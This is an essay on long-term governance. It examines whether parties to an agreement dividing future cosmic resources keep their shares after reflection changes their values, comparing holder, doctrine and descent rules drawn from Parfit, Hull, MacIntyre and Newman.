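# Whether parties to a division of the future remain the same after their values change under reflection

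## Dividing the future among views that may change

A division of the future is an agreement that gives each of several parties a share of the resources that people and their descendants may one day control. Most of those resources lie in other star systems and galaxies. A party can be a group of people, an institution or a view, meaning a set of values and principles about what resources are for. Writers on the long-term future have proposed such agreements to help people with incompatible moral and political aims avoid a contest that one side wins outright.

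The agreement would have to hold for a very long time, during which the parties would continue to reflect. Reflection is the extended thinking, learning and argument through which people revise their values. It may cause a party's values to drift gradually, for better or worse. It may also split a party into two or more parties with different values, or lead a party to merge with another so that both act on one set of values. Eventually, somebody will claim a share because of a connection to an original party whose values the claimant no longer holds. This raises the question of whether the claimant is still that party and, if not, who the share belongs to.

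### Why rivals might divide the future instead of fighting over it

Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines two movements racing to build the first AI powerful enough to let its owners impose their values everywhere. Deep ecologists want to keep wild ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them. Animal welfarists want to end most of that suffering, even if most habitats disappear. Each side has an even chance of winning and rates victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so the race is worth 50 to each. Suppose they settle instead, and the welfarists remove 60 percent of the suffering animals, choosing those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that no large animal depends on. The welfarists also keep some specimens of everything and add lifelike robots and painless simulations. If the ecologists also rate the result at about 60, each side is guaranteed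 about 60 instead of a gamble worth 50.

The gain there comes from choosing carefully what each side gives up. Risk aversion is a separate reason to settle, and it applies even when the parties don't choose the terms carefully. Tomasik gives the example of an egoist who wants one immortal copy of herself. She needs only a tiny part of the universe, so a guaranteed tiny part is worth far more to her than a small chance of owning everything. This reasoning fails for a party with increasing returns, such as one that thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. For that party, an even chance of getting all the available matter, M, is worth half of M², while a sure half of the matter is worth only a quarter of M², so it would rather gamble. Tomasik thinks such parties are rare but does not rule them out.

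In *Moral Trade*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2015) calls the first kind of gain moral trade, which he defines as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In his example, Victoria is a vegetarian for the sake of animals, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty but sees no moral objection to eating meat. They agree that Paul will stop eating meat and Victoria will give 1 percent of her income to the poor. Each makes a small sacrifice and thinks the exchange makes the world better.

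Either friend can end the bargain at any time, which releases them both. Victoria also has to trust that Paul would not have become a vegetarian anyway. Ord calls this counterfactual trust and notes that it gets harder over long periods, since Paul may be sure of his plans for this year but can hardly vouch for later ones. If Paul comes to share Victoria's opinion of animals, she no longer gains anything from the bargain. She can then end it, but a division of galaxies would presumably be harder to end.

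Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill consider moral trade at that scale in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how advanced AI could shape the long-term future. They describe a majority with fairly ordinary ideas of a good society and a minority of total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing. The majority takes the Milky Way, the minority takes every other reachable galaxy, and each group gets a future close to the best it can imagine.

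They expect much smaller gains from trade when both parties want as much as possible for very specific uses. For example, Annie and Bob agree that worship matters most but worship different gods, and no activity serves both. Either could gain more by trading with Claudia, who mainly cares about the environment. So a trade can stop being worthwhile when the parties' values change, even if they become more alike.

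### Why the agreement would come before the reflection

Insurance has to be bought before the loss occurs. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies the same logic to agreements made around the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. Its main case is the United States and China, neither of which knows who would gain a lead large enough to take nearly everything. If both fear ending up with almost nothing, both prefer a guaranteed share to the gamble while the odds are near even. As one country pulls ahead, the joint benefit of a deal shrinks, and once that country is sure of winning, it has no selfish reason to sign.

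Some deals depend on ignorance about morality. The same essay describes Ava, who would be strongly motivated to do good if there turned out to be objective facts about it, and Ben, whose motives do not depend on whether there are. Ben could agree to pay Ava if an arbiter they both trust concludes that such facts exist, and Ava could agree to pay Ben if the arbiter concludes that they don't. Each then gets resources in the case where those resources matter more to that person. But they can make this deal only while the answer is unknown. Finding the answer is a large part of the purpose of reflection, so parties who reflect first will lose the chance to make some of these deals.

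Distance is another reason to negotiate early. Tomasik calculates that a single round of negotiation across our supercluster, which is 110 million light-years wide, would take about 110 million years. He concludes that the easiest time to divide things up is before the first probes leave. He also thinks the terms would depend on each side's chance of winning a fight, regardless of anyone's intuitions about fairness. It seems to follow that the shares in an early agreement would reflect each side's strength at the time of signing.

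There is a respectable case for waiting. Free information about the world never lowers the expected value of a decision, and *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) extends this familiar result to information about one's own values. Under broad conditions, refining one's values is beneficial in expectation if it takes a reasonable amount of resources. Refinement also widens the set of available bargains, so every party expects to do strictly better under Nash bargaining, which picks the outcome with the largest product of the parties' gains.

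That counts against signing in ignorance, though perhaps less than it first appears. The proofs assume that refinement takes negligible time and effort, but time is short when one side may soon pull ahead. A wider choice of bargains also doesn't help a party that has meanwhile lost the power to insist on any of them. So people will probably sign an agreement early, and for good reasons, while they still expect to revise their values.

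### What reflection is likely to do to values

In 2018 MacAskill spoke of a "long reflection" in which 10 billion people might debate moral questions for 10,000 years. By 2026 some in the field were considering weeks or months, on the assumption that AI systems would do most of the thinking. Torges (2026), in *How long is the long reflection?*, objects that this conflates two processes. Learning means coming to more accurate beliefs, and AI can speed it up enormously. Becoming means changing what one values. An AI system might simulate a woman's future reflection and tell her that she would end up valuing a particular crystalline structure above all else, but hearing this would not make her value it. She would have to go through the experience and practice that produce the change, which Torges thinks takes something like a human life. If he is right, the parties' values will still be changing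 long after AI has helped them settle the facts.

If reflection led everyone to the same values, it would matter little who held which share, because all the holders would use their shares alike. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that reflection probably won't do this. People today agree on health, wealth and autonomy largely because these are useful for almost any purpose. If people had far greater power over their surroundings, those who think wellbeing is pleasure would build very different lives from those who think it is the satisfaction of preferences, and each group might find the other's lives close to worthless. Present agreement is also partly the result of pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president announced a revelation after years of pressure from the federal government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

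They point out that people have reflected very little so far, so views that are close now may move far apart with more reflection. Two walkers who leave the same spot are still close together after ten metres, whichever directions they take, but after a hundred miles even a slight difference in direction has put them far apart.

The picture rests on an argument about the nature of morality. If some moral facts hold regardless of what anyone thinks, reflective people may well come to the same moral beliefs, but they may not care to act on them. If there are no such facts, the usual substitute is idealisation, which defines what is right for a person as what that person would want with better information and clearer thought. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that this leaves many free choices. Two people could both arrive at classical utilitarianism, the doctrine that only the total balance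 of pleasure over pain matters, and still disagree about which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently.

Idealising a person's values involves choices that correcting factual errors and plain contradictions does not settle. The person must decide how to resolve contradictions among their preferences, or whether consistency matters to them at all. They must also decide how to weigh first intuitions against a theory's simplicity and explanatory power, which arguments ought to persuade them, and how far from their starting point they are willing to end up.

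Moorhouse and MacAskill have in mind people who begin with different outlooks, but the argument also applies to people who begin with the same one. Two sincere adherents of one view could make these choices differently and end up disagreeing, with neither having grounds to call the other's procedure mistaken. Reflection could therefore split existing views as well as keep different views from converging. Moorhouse and MacAskill also expect some people to accept only a restricted kind of reflection, one that cannot lead them away from their religion, say, or their environmentalism. A party made up of such people might barely change while the values of other parties changed greatly.

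These claims are untested, since nobody has reflected for a thousand years. The random walk model assumes that values do not tend toward a common point, but some evidence suggests they do. The World Values Survey finds that societies tend to shift toward secular values and self-expression as they grow richer. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that this may reflect one contingent wave of liberalism, the needs of industrial economies, or pressure to conform in a connected world, none of which need last. Tomasik denies that moral opinion moves at random and expects concern for animals to grow a great deal, so he would not settle early for a small concession to the cause of wild animals. Values change on either view, but the two views differ on whether anyone can predict the direction. A party that thinks it can will want its share to grow as it gains followers.

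### What a change of values does to a division

Nardo's *Stratified Utopia* (2025) shows how much can depend on whether the parties remain the same after their values change. Nardo sorts human values into mundane and exotic ones. Mundane values, such as raising children and going to parties, can be satisfied with a modest amount of nearby resources. Exotic values, such as maximising total wellbeing, can use any amount of matter at any distance. Nardo proposes giving the resources near Earth to mundane values and the distant galaxies to exotic ones.

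A small model shows how both sides can do better by dividing resources by distance than by splitting everything evenly. Let x and y be the fractions of near and distant resources that go to exotic values. The mundane side scores 100(1 − x) + (1 − y), and the exotic side scores x + 100y. If they split everything evenly, each scores 50.5. If the mundane side takes all the near resources and the exotic side takes all the distant ones, each scores 100.

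The following inference from the arithmetic is not in Nardo's essay. Suppose that after the division the mundane party reflects and comes to value near and distant resources exactly as the exotic party does. It still holds everything near Earth and nothing else. By its new values, that holding is worth 1, whereas half of everything would have been worth 50.5. The bargain was excellent by the party's old values but is very bad by its new ones, so the party now has a strong motive to reopen it.

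Nardo lists persistence as a separate premise of the argument, alongside efficient allocation, a rough balance of influence between mundane and exotic values, and the assumption that the two still call for different resources. Nardo gives persistence 30 percent, the lowest of the four, and the others 75, 50 and 45 percent, for a product of about 5 percent. Nardo acknowledges that these are loose guesses.

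The essay gives two reasons an allocation might persist: binding commitments, perhaps with an AI system in control of the resources, and the possibility that defending territory is much easier than seizing it. But agreements made today might not bind anyone in the far future, and a party that starts to care about a resource will try to get it. The premise that an allocation lasts covers two different cases. Values may stay the same, or the allocation may survive a change in values. Only in the second case does anyone need to know whether a changed party is still entitled to its share.

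Very little has been written directly on this question. Tomasik remarks that a perfect compromise at the start would work forever only if agents could reliably preserve their goals for billions of years, which he doubts. Forethought notes that each side may be unsure how its collective values will evolve, and treats this as a reason for a time limit. Like Nardo's premise, these remarks concern whether a division would last, and none of them settles who would have a right to what.

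### Holding a share, using it and changing its size

Suppose that the adherents of three views, A, B and C, sign a division that gives A 50 percent of future resources, B 30 percent and C 20 percent. After a long period of reflection, most of A's signers, or their descendants, have come to believe roughly what B's adherents believed at the signing. A few still hold A's original doctrine. The 50 percent might belong to the majority, because they make up most of the group that signed for A, or to the few, because they still hold its doctrine. B's adherents might even claim that the share is now theirs.

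Who holds a share is a separate question from what the holder may do with it. Harry Lloyd's 2022 report on moral uncertainty for the Happier Lives Institute shows how easily the two can be treated as one. Lloyd considers a donor who is unsure which moral theory is true, and proposes that she divide her resources among the theories she finds credible and let each use its part "as it sees fit". If she has 60 percent confidence in a theory that favours global health, that theory directs 60 percent of her giving. Because a theory does not change, naming it as the holder also settles how the share is used. People can change their minds, so when they are the holders the two questions need separate answers. A's majority might keep the 50 percent under an agreement that forbids all parties to build weapons with their shares, or under one that does not restrict their use. Forethought raises the option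 of limiting early deals to ownership.

Parties can dispute the sizes of their shares even when no party has changed. For example, C's adherents might believe what they always did but have won over most of the population. No one doubts that they are C or objects to what they do with their 20 percent, but they want a larger share, and they would have got one if the bargaining had happened later.

In an actual dispute, these questions would be mixed together. If most of A came to agree with B, B's adherents might protest that A "has no right to half any more". They could mean that the people who now hold the share are not the party that signed, that those people are spending it on something it was never for, or that a 50–30–20 split makes no sense now that A and B want the same things. A clause on permitted uses would address the second complaint and a date for renegotiation would address the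 third, but neither would settle whether the people who hold the share are still A.

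## Deciding what kind of thing holds a share

Whether those people are still A depends on what the signatories meant by "A". If the clause is only "A gets 50 percent", the share could belong to the people or organisation that signed, to the doctrine they believed on that day, or to a school of thought that would go on developing.

Each reading corresponds to a rule the drafters could adopt. Under the holder rule, the share stays with the people or institution that held it, whatever they come to value. Under the doctrine rule, it stays with the values as they stood at the signing. Under the descent rule, it passes to the view that developed out of the original one by an approved process. Philosophers worked out the ideas behind these rules for persons, clubs and scientific theories, so applying them to a division of the future is an inference.

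### Leaving the share with its holders

A woman who inherits a cattle farm and then becomes a vegetarian still owns the cattle. Nobody has to examine her beliefs to determine who owns the farm, and she can't lose it because of any conclusion she reaches about animals. Under the holder rule, a share of the future would work the same way. This matters if the parties want honest reflection, because people think less freely when they could lose everything they have by changing their minds.

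The rule needs an account of what makes a later person the same person as the signer. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes two relations that could provide one. Psychological connectedness consists of direct links between a person at two times, such as remembering an earlier experience, carrying out an earlier intention, or still having an earlier belief, desire or character trait. Connectedness comes in degrees. Parfit counts it as strong when the number of direct links over a day is at least half the number that hold, over every day, in the lives of nearly all actual people. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. A woman of eighty may have few direct links to herself at twenty, but she has many to herself yesterday, who had many to herself the day before, and so on back to her youth.

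Identity is transitive, meaning that if X is the same person as Y, and Y is the same person as Z, then X is the same person as Z. Continuity is also transitive, but strong connectedness is not, so Parfit concludes that a psychological account of identity must appeal to continuity. On such an account, a signer who reflected for a thousand years could give up every value she began with and still be the same person, provided that she remained strongly connected from each day to the next. One version also requires the changes to have normal causes, such as ageing or experience, so anyone who radically altered her character by tampering with her brain against her wishes would break its continuity.

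Her case is weaker if it rests on connectedness. In the earlier article *Personal Identity* (1971), Parfit imagines beings with everlasting bodies whose memories, ambitions and characters last for only a limited time. Such a life is continuous throughout, but its distant parts are not directly linked. Parfit thinks these beings would do better to say of something in the distant past, "It was not I who did that, but an earlier self." Anyone who signed a division and lived to see distant galaxies put to use would be much like them.

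Parfit also suggests that connectedness matters more in survival than continuity does. If a claim to a share depended on connectedness, it would fade over the ages without ending on any particular date. Parfit lets each speaker decide where one self ends and the next begins, and he thinks two people can decide differently without either being mistaken. So if a claimant insisted that she signed the agreement, and her rival insisted that only an ancestor of her present self did, the drafters would have to choose, because no further fact would show who was right.

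The parties may not need to worry about fading psychological connections. Parfit started from what a person has reason to care about in her own future and drew moral conclusions from it. Steuwer (2020), in *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters*, rejects that inference. If Steuwer is right, a signer might reasonably care little about the person she will be in ten thousand years, and that person could still be entitled to everything the signer holds.

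Most holders of a share would be groups, and philosophers disagree about what keeps a group the same. *Social Groups and the Problem of Persistence through Change* (Lasagni 2022) explains that some identify a group with its members, so that a journal's editorial board becomes a different group when one editor retires and another takes her place. Others identify it by its structure, the network of roles and relations that its members occupy. In ordinary practice, people identify groups by structure. When Amy Coney Barrett succeeded Ruth Bader Ginsburg on the United States Supreme Court, everyone considered it the same court, although the two disagreed on many legal questions.

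Lasagni thinks a group can also survive changes to its structure, within limits. Italians voted in 2020 to cut their parliament from 945 members to 600, but it remained the same parliament. Lasagni proposes looking for the limits in the social facts that give a group its structure, which for a parliament would presumably include the constitution. Particular members can also be essential to a group's identity. The band Florence and the Machine has replaced musicians without becoming a different band, but fans would probably not consider it the same band if its singer, Florence Welch, left.

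An institution can also have a position that most of its members reject. List and Pettit (2011) argue in *Group Agency* that group agents exist over and above the individuals who compose them. For example, three trustees might have to decide whether to fill a galaxy with new minds, having agreed to do so only if the minds would be happy and if adding happy minds makes the world better. One trustee accepts both claims, another accepts only the first, and the third accepts only the second. If they vote on the claims separately, each passes by two to one and the plan goes ahead, but if they vote on the plan itself, it fails by two to one. A change of voting procedure could therefore change what the institution does with its share even if no trustee has changed her mind, and under the holder rule the institution would still keep that share.

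The holder rule is much harder to apply to a loose movement. Lasagni's account covers only organised groups, such as churches. The philosopher Katherine Ritchie distinguishes these from groups whose members only share an attribute, such as everyone who minds about the suffering of wild animals. If the members share only a view, anyone who gives it up has left the group, and the holder rule gives the same result as a rule about belief. To avoid this, the members would need to draw up a list of names or found an organisation before they signed. An organisation might also let only believers hold office, in which case its members would have chosen something close to the doctrine rule for themselves.

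Under the holder rule, a share can be used for what its holders signed the agreement to prevent. If the animal welfarists in Tomasik's example adopted deep ecology, they could spend their whole share on preserving the suffering they had once wanted to end. That may be acceptable if good arguments persuaded them, but the rule rewards every kind of persuasion, including deceit and pressure. If a board of nine people controlled a galaxy, a rival could gain the use of it by winning over five of them.

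### Tying the share to the doctrine

Many signatories would say that they were bargaining for a cause rather than for themselves. Someone who wants wild animals to stop suffering may not mind who is in charge, but she would want the share to remain devoted to that purpose even if her own descendants lost interest in it.

The doctrine rule suits her if a view is an abstract content, like a recipe. Changing a view's principles then makes it a different view, just as changing a recipe's ingredients makes it a different recipe, whoever cooks from it. Michael Bradie (1991), in *The Evolution of Scientific Lineages*, makes the comparison with chemical elements. If every hydrogen atom in the universe disappeared, there would still be a "slot" for hydrogen, and any new atom with the right structure would fill it. People commonly think about religious belief this way, counting someone as a believer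 if she accepts that God exists, however she came to accept it.

Under this rule, nobody can increase a view's share by converting people who hold another. The other parties also know what they have agreed to. C's adherents could read B's doctrine before signing, decide they could accept a future in which 30 percent of resources served it, and rely on that afterwards.

It is hard to decide how much of the doctrine counts. Suppose B's adherents believe that all suffering is bad and that fish can't suffer, and then discover that fish can. They change their policy on fish without changing any basic value. If every belief counts, they no longer hold the original view and have lost their share by correcting a mistake. If only the basic principles count, the text may leave too much open, and two utilitarians with different ideas of wellbeing could each claim to be the only true adherent.

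Some doctrines also include a commitment to follow the best argument. An adherent who gives up every other tenet for good reasons still honors that commitment. If drafters prevented the other tenets from changing, they would override part of the doctrine they meant to protect.

At worst, the rule produces a share that serves a doctrine nobody believes. Trustees would carry out the doctrine in some region of space for as long as the agreement lasted, perhaps thinking the work pointless or even cruel. If the signatories had made a moral mistake, reflection could not correct it there. A successor who began to doubt the doctrine would also know that she might lose her say over the share, which would give her a strong reason to stop reflecting or keep quiet.

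### Letting the share follow a line of descent

Biologists decide whether an animal belongs to a species by looking at its ancestry rather than a permanent list of traits, and its remote descendants may look quite different. The philosopher David Hull thought the same was true of scientific ideas. *A Mechanism and Its Metaphysics* (Hull 1988) defines a lineage as something that persists indefinitely, in the same or an altered state, as a result of replication. Ideas replicate when one scientist learns them from another. A lineage can change without limit as long as its genealogical connection is unbroken. On this account, as Bradie explains, Darwinians are people who learned from and interacted with one another in the right ways, and they need not share any core beliefs.

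Alasdair MacIntyre gives a different reason for defining a tradition by its history. He argues in *After Virtue* (1981) that a tradition in good order consists partly of an argument about the goods that give it its purpose. The life of a university, for example, includes a continuing argument about what a university ought to be. MacIntyre thinks a tradition without such conflict is dying or dead. *MacIntyre, Narrative Rationality and Faith* explains that, on his account, a tradition develops as its adherents find inadequacies in their beliefs and reformulate the beliefs to overcome them, and their successors later do the same. If B is a tradition of this kind, its doctrine at the signing was only one stage of an argument, and there is little reason to give that stage a share forever.

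The best argument for the descent rule is that B's adherents could learn that fish suffer, or even revise their idea of what suffering is, and keep the share. A member who simply went over to A would not take any of the share with her. Founders who expected their successors to know more than they did might well prefer this rule to the other two.

The same freedom produces the rule's worst result. Bradie imagines a scientist who holds a simple claim, p, and teaches it to a student. Each student in the line modifies the doctrine slightly before passing it on, until somebody believes not-p. If descent is all that matters, the first and last scientists hold the same view. Bradie finds this "a bit fishy", though not certainly wrong, and offers a mock conversation in which a believer tells an atheist how glad she is that they share a religious tradition. Requiring every step to go through an approved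 process would not rule this out, since each step might be a reasonable answer to a real problem. Oddly, the rule would also exclude from B's line someone who arrived at B's doctrine independently and agreed with it in every detail.

One remedy is to require that part of the doctrine survive. *Between Hull and a Hard Core* (2007) argues, against Hull, that a scientific research programme must keep certain key tenets. Its purpose is to direct the search for answers to a particular family of questions, and without those tenets it would lack the cohesion to inspire and guide that research. MacIntyre likewise thinks that some core of shared belief has to survive every break in a tradition. A protected core would stop p from turning into not-p, but the drafters would have to say which tenets belong to it, which is the doctrine rule's problem on a smaller scale. They would also have to say which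 processes of change they approve.

A party's ordinary name does not settle what kind of thing holds its share. Bradie points out that "Christian" can mean someone in a line of descent from the founders of the faith, whatever she believes, or someone who holds certain beliefs, wherever she got them. A share granted "to the Christians" could be read either way, as could one granted to utilitarians or environmentalists.

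### How the rules divide the same resources

In the division described earlier, A has 50 percent of resources, B has 30 and C has 20. Suppose that each of B's members controls an equal part of B's share. After long reflection, a third of them adopt A's view. The rest revise B into a new view, B*, by a process that the agreement allows. The members of A and C keep their views, and nobody believes the original B any more. The table gives the percentage of all resources that would serve each view.

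| Rule | A's view | Original B | B* | C's view | Who controls B's 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holder rule | 60 | 0 | 20 | 20 | Converts to A control 10, adherents of B* control 20 |
| Doctrine rule | 50 | 30 | 0 | 20 | Trustees, who need not believe B |
| Descent rule | 50 | 0 | 30 | 20 | Adherents of B* |

Under the holder rule, the converts keep their 10 points and use them for A's purposes. As a result, 60 points now go toward those purposes, though A's original members still control only 50. The other two-thirds of B's people keep their 20 points and use them for B*. This result depends on individuals holding the shares. If B were a single institution that decided by majority vote, B*'s supporters would outvote the converts and direct all 30 points, as they would under the descent rule.

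Under the doctrine rule, neither group qualifies, because neither believes what B's adherents believed at the signing. Trustees use the 30 points as the original doctrine requires. The converts lose their 10 points, but the 50 that A's members control still serve the view the converts now hold. No resources serve B*, even though it may differ from B in only one tenet.

The descent rule gives all 30 points to the adherents of B*, because B* is the view that developed out of B. The converts get nothing because they have joined another line. They might protest that a third of the share was theirs. The others could reply that someone who resigns from a club doesn't take part of the clubhouse with her. A convert who foresaw this would do better to stay in B, keep quiet about her conversion and try to move B towards A.

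C has 20 points in every row, but its members still have something at stake. If the parties ever make joint decisions by voting in proportion to their resources, a party with 60 points would have a majority, while one with 50 would not. Under the holder rule, a change of mind among B's people could therefore leave C permanently outvoted.

### Two parties that exchange views

The members of A and B might instead argue for a century and convert each other, so that everyone who believed A now believes B, and the reverse. Under the holder rule, A's original members keep their 50 points and spend them on B's purposes. The resources serving B's view rise from 30 to 50, and those serving A's view fall from 50 to 30. Under the doctrine rule, 50 points still serve A's view, but A's original members must hand control of them to B's original members and take over 30 points in return.

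If the parties could foresee the exchange, each would want one rule at the signing and the other after the exchange. While A's people believe A, they want 50 points to serve A, so they prefer the doctrine rule. Once they believe B, they want 50 points to serve B, so they prefer the holder rule. B's people go from preferring the holder rule to preferring the doctrine rule. The parties therefore can't settle the matter by asking which rule each group wants, because each group's preference changes with its beliefs.

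The descent rule gives different answers depending on how the exchange happened. If the two groups converted each other, A's people learned their present beliefs from B's adherents. By Hull's standard those beliefs belong to B's line, and the result is the same as under the doctrine rule. If the groups never spoke, and A's people reached B's view by gradually developing their own, their view descends from A. They then keep the 50 points even though they agree with B's founders about everything. Defenders of the descent rule have to accept that people with the same beliefs can be entitled to very different amounts because of how they came to hold them.

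An exchange of values does less harm when the parties' shares differ in kind rather than size. In Nardo's model of near and distant resources, such an exchange would cut each party's score from 100 to 1. Both parties would then want to swap holdings, and if the agreement allows transfers, they can return to 100 without anyone deciding which party is which. When the shares differ in size, A's people have no such reason to swap 50 points for 30.

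### A view that dies out and returns

Suppose the last believers in C die without converting anyone. Three hundred years later, a group of students finds C's writings and adopts the whole doctrine.

Under the holder rule, the students have no claim, because C's 20 points went to the heirs of its last believers or stayed with an institution whose members now believe something else. If neither exists, the share has no holder, and the agreement needs a default. Under the doctrine rule, trustees have looked after the 20 points for three centuries, and the students can claim to be the adherents the trustees were waiting for. A share that large would also attract people who only pretend to believe in C, so the trustees would need a way to test sincerity.

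The descent rule might include the students, because they learned C's doctrine by reading C's writings. Bradie notes that Hull's theory gives books and articles a part in the spread of ideas, alongside the scientists who write them. Someone who arrived at the same doctrine without ever seeing C's writings would still be excluded. Similarly, on Hull's account, an extinct species does not return even if creatures exactly like its members evolve again, because the new creatures lack the right ancestry.

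Parfit discusses a similar case involving a club. The members stop meeting, and years later some of them form a club with the same name and rules. Have they reconvened the old club or started another exactly like it? The old rules or the law might settle this. If neither does, and the people involved have no answer of their own, Parfit thinks the question has no answer, and he calls it empty. Someone who knew everything about the meetings and the rules would know all there was to know.

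People can leave the question about the club unanswered, but somebody has to control C's 20 points. The club could have had a rule about reconvening, and a division could have one too, stating how long trustees must keep a share for a view without adherents, what a revival requires and who receives the share if none occurs. In *The Importance of Self-Identity* (1971), Parfit argues that a certain kind of resurrection would be as good as survival, even without the same body. This gives the students only limited support, because Parfit thinks what matters most in survival is a person's psychological connections, and the students have C's values but none of its believers' memories or plans.

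### Whether anyone can owe a view anything

The doctrine rule seems to treat the view itself as the owner of the share. But if a view is an abstract content, nothing can make it worse off. C's doctrine is the same whether twenty percent of the universe serves it or none does. The rule is precise because a content can't change, but that also makes it hard to see how anyone could wrong a content by taking its share away.

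People do, in a sense, give resources to ideas. Lloyd's donor sets aside a budget for each moral theory she finds credible. But she owes the theories nothing. She is trying to act well while uncertain, and she would stop funding a theory if she lost all confidence in it. Charitable trusts are a harder case, since trustees may hold money for a purpose, such as relieving poverty, rather than for a particular owner. Even then, some people benefit from the purpose, and in England a public official can sue the trustees if they misuse the money.

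A defender of the doctrine rule might say instead that the duty is to the signatories, who accepted the agreement so that their values would have a share. If they are alive and have changed their minds, they can release the others from that duty, and it is unclear who else could object. If they died still believing the doctrine, the defender must argue that the dead can have claims on the living. Many people already assume this when they carry out a will, though a division of the future might have to hold for a million years, far longer than almost any will.

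The duty might also be owed to the other parties. C's members may have accepted B's 30 percent because they could tolerate what B's adherents meant to do with it. If B* involves something C's members find monstrous, they have a complaint regardless of what anyone owes to B. But a limit on permitted uses would meet that complaint while letting B's people keep the share.

Living adherents have the most straightforward claim. If even one person still believes the original B, she can say that she kept to the terms while everyone around her changed, and that the share was for people like her. The doctrine only identifies her as the person entitled to the share, as descent or membership might, so it doesn't have to own anything itself. Once no adherents remain, the doctrine rule can be justified only by a debt to the dead or to the other parties, because otherwise the trustees are managing 30 percent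 of the universe on no one's behalf.

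## Testing whether a view that has drifted is still the same party

Under the descent rule, somebody has to decide which changes of belief a share survives. A holder rule with exceptions requires similar decisions. For example, if converts keep their shares unless somebody deceived them, someone has to find out how they were converted. A judge could look at what changed, what caused the change, or how much of the earlier view is left.

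### What changed and what caused it

*Premise one* (Ammann, 2023) distinguishes three kinds of value change. In replacement, a new value takes the place of an old one on the same issue. For example, Anna eats meat, comes to believe animals matter morally, and becomes a vegetarian. In development, a person gains a value without losing any, as when Bob comes to value compassion while still valuing courage. In refinement, a person adopts a more detailed version of a value she already has. Clara used to think honesty meant not knowingly saying false things, and now thinks it also rules out deceiving people with true statements.

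A rule that lets a party keep its share when its values are developed or refined, but not when they are replaced, would be hard to apply because people can describe the same change in several ways. Anna might say that she always objected to harming anyone who matters, and has only refined her idea of who matters. Developing new values can also leave less for the original one when a party's share is fixed. If a party adds nine values and gives each the same weight as its original one, the original purpose gets a tenth of the share, though nobody has given it up.

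A claimant could also argue that the party's deepest value never changed. In one of Ammann's examples, someone who likes chocolates wants a yellow box because she thinks it contains some. She loses interest when she learns that it is empty, but her basic values stay the same. Garry, who learns to love poetry, is a less clear case, because perhaps he only ever valued pleasure and has found another source of it. If a judge accepts that description, almost any change will count as a new way of pursuing something the party already valued.

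A similar argument is that the new value was present from the start in a hidden form. Ammann replies with the example of a child who hates violence. The child might grow up to be a pacifist, or might decide that violence is rarest where the state has a monopoly on force. Since either could happen, neither adult view was already present in the child. It seems to follow that two successors with opposed policies could both correctly trace their values to the same founders.

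Some change in values is unavoidable. People start life with an incomplete picture of the world, and Ammann argues that they must form new values when they meet something they had never considered. A rule that took away a party's share of the future after any change in its values would eventually take away every share.

Brewer sorts apparent changes of values in a way that drafters might find more useful. Some only correct beliefs about the world, and others clear up confusion about what a concept covers. The rest change the values themselves, either at a basic level or in smaller matters such as a taste for jazz. Brewer suggests that people can endorse better information and more consistent reasoning in advance, even if nervous about a process that would alter their basic values. Founders could likewise approve the correction of factual mistakes without knowing what their successors would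 discover.

The cause of a change in view can matter even when the resulting view is the same. Suppose a member of an egalitarian party comes to accept great inequality. She might have learned new facts about how inequality affects the poor, noticed that her old reasoning only showed that poverty was bad, or been persuaded by a philosopher that comparisons between people don't matter. She might instead have stopped noticing inequality after years in a city where mansions stand beside tents, or found it easier to agree with colleagues who all admired wealth. Or a rival party that wanted her vote might have cut her off from her friends and told her invented stories.

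She could have offered her earlier self the facts, the correction and the philosopher's argument as reasons. Habituation and social pressure could have led her to almost any conclusion, but a judge could hardly disqualify everyone influenced by habit or pressure, because people acquire many ordinary attachments that way. Pressure can also make people obey without changing their values. Ammann sets aside the person who obeys at gunpoint for this reason. But obedience can turn into conviction over time, as the Mormons' rejection of polygamy illustrates.

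Illness can change people's values without giving them a reason to change and without anyone doing wrong. Franklin-Hall (2024), in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, considers people with dementia who no longer value things that used to matter to them. We don't ordinarily consult people's former values when deciding what is best for them, and Franklin-Hall asks whether we should in these cases. A rule that disqualified only changes caused by a wrongdoer would not cover a party whose members' values had changed through illness.

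### Newman's seven notes

John Henry Newman, an English clergyman who became a Roman Catholic in 1845, faced a similar question about his new church. Critics said that its doctrines were corruptions of early Christianity. In *Genuine Developments Contrasted with Corruptions*, a chapter of his *Essay on the Development of Christian Doctrine* (1845, revised in 1878), he replied that they were genuine developments and gave seven "notes", or signs, for telling developments from corruptions. He admitted that some notes were more convincing than others. *The characteristics of authentic development of doctrine according to John Henry Newman* describes their practical application as still open for research. Using them to judge claims to a share of the future is an inference.

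In one hypothetical case, a party's founders valued human happiness and wanted to fill other worlds with happy people. Their successors first extend this concern to animals and artificial minds. Later members decide that happiness matters because it involves complete absorption in something worthwhile. They build minds capable of far deeper absorption, and those minds come to value K, a pattern of computation that no human can understand and that can exist without anyone feeling anything. K's adherents think happiness was only ever a rough approximation to it, and they have begun to turn the party's inhabited worlds into machinery for producing K.

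*Preservation of type* means keeping the same basic form, as an animal does when it grows up. Newman says that monasteries lose their claim to their endowments if they neglect their Rule, which is close to saying that a party can forfeit its share. But he allows for great changes in appearance, since a butterfly looks nothing like a grub. He also warns against relying on instinct, because St Peter was shocked to learn that he could eat unclean animals, although this was implicit in his own faith. *Newman's Analysis of Development* similarly counts Stoicism as one view from the Greek philosopher Cleanthes to the emperor Marcus Aurelius, about four centuries later. K fails this test if the founders' type was "making people happy", because it then has nothing in common with their view, but it may pass if the type was "producing the most valuable thing possible".

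The test of *continuity of principles* gives a clearer result. For Newman, doctrines are about facts and grow, while principles are general and permanent. Two people who believe that worldly goods don't last may respond in opposite ways, one with enjoyment and the other with self-denial, because their principles differ. A faithful development has to keep both the original doctrine and the original principle. K's adherents may have kept the principle of following the best argument, but they fail the test because they have given up the doctrine that happiness is good in itself.

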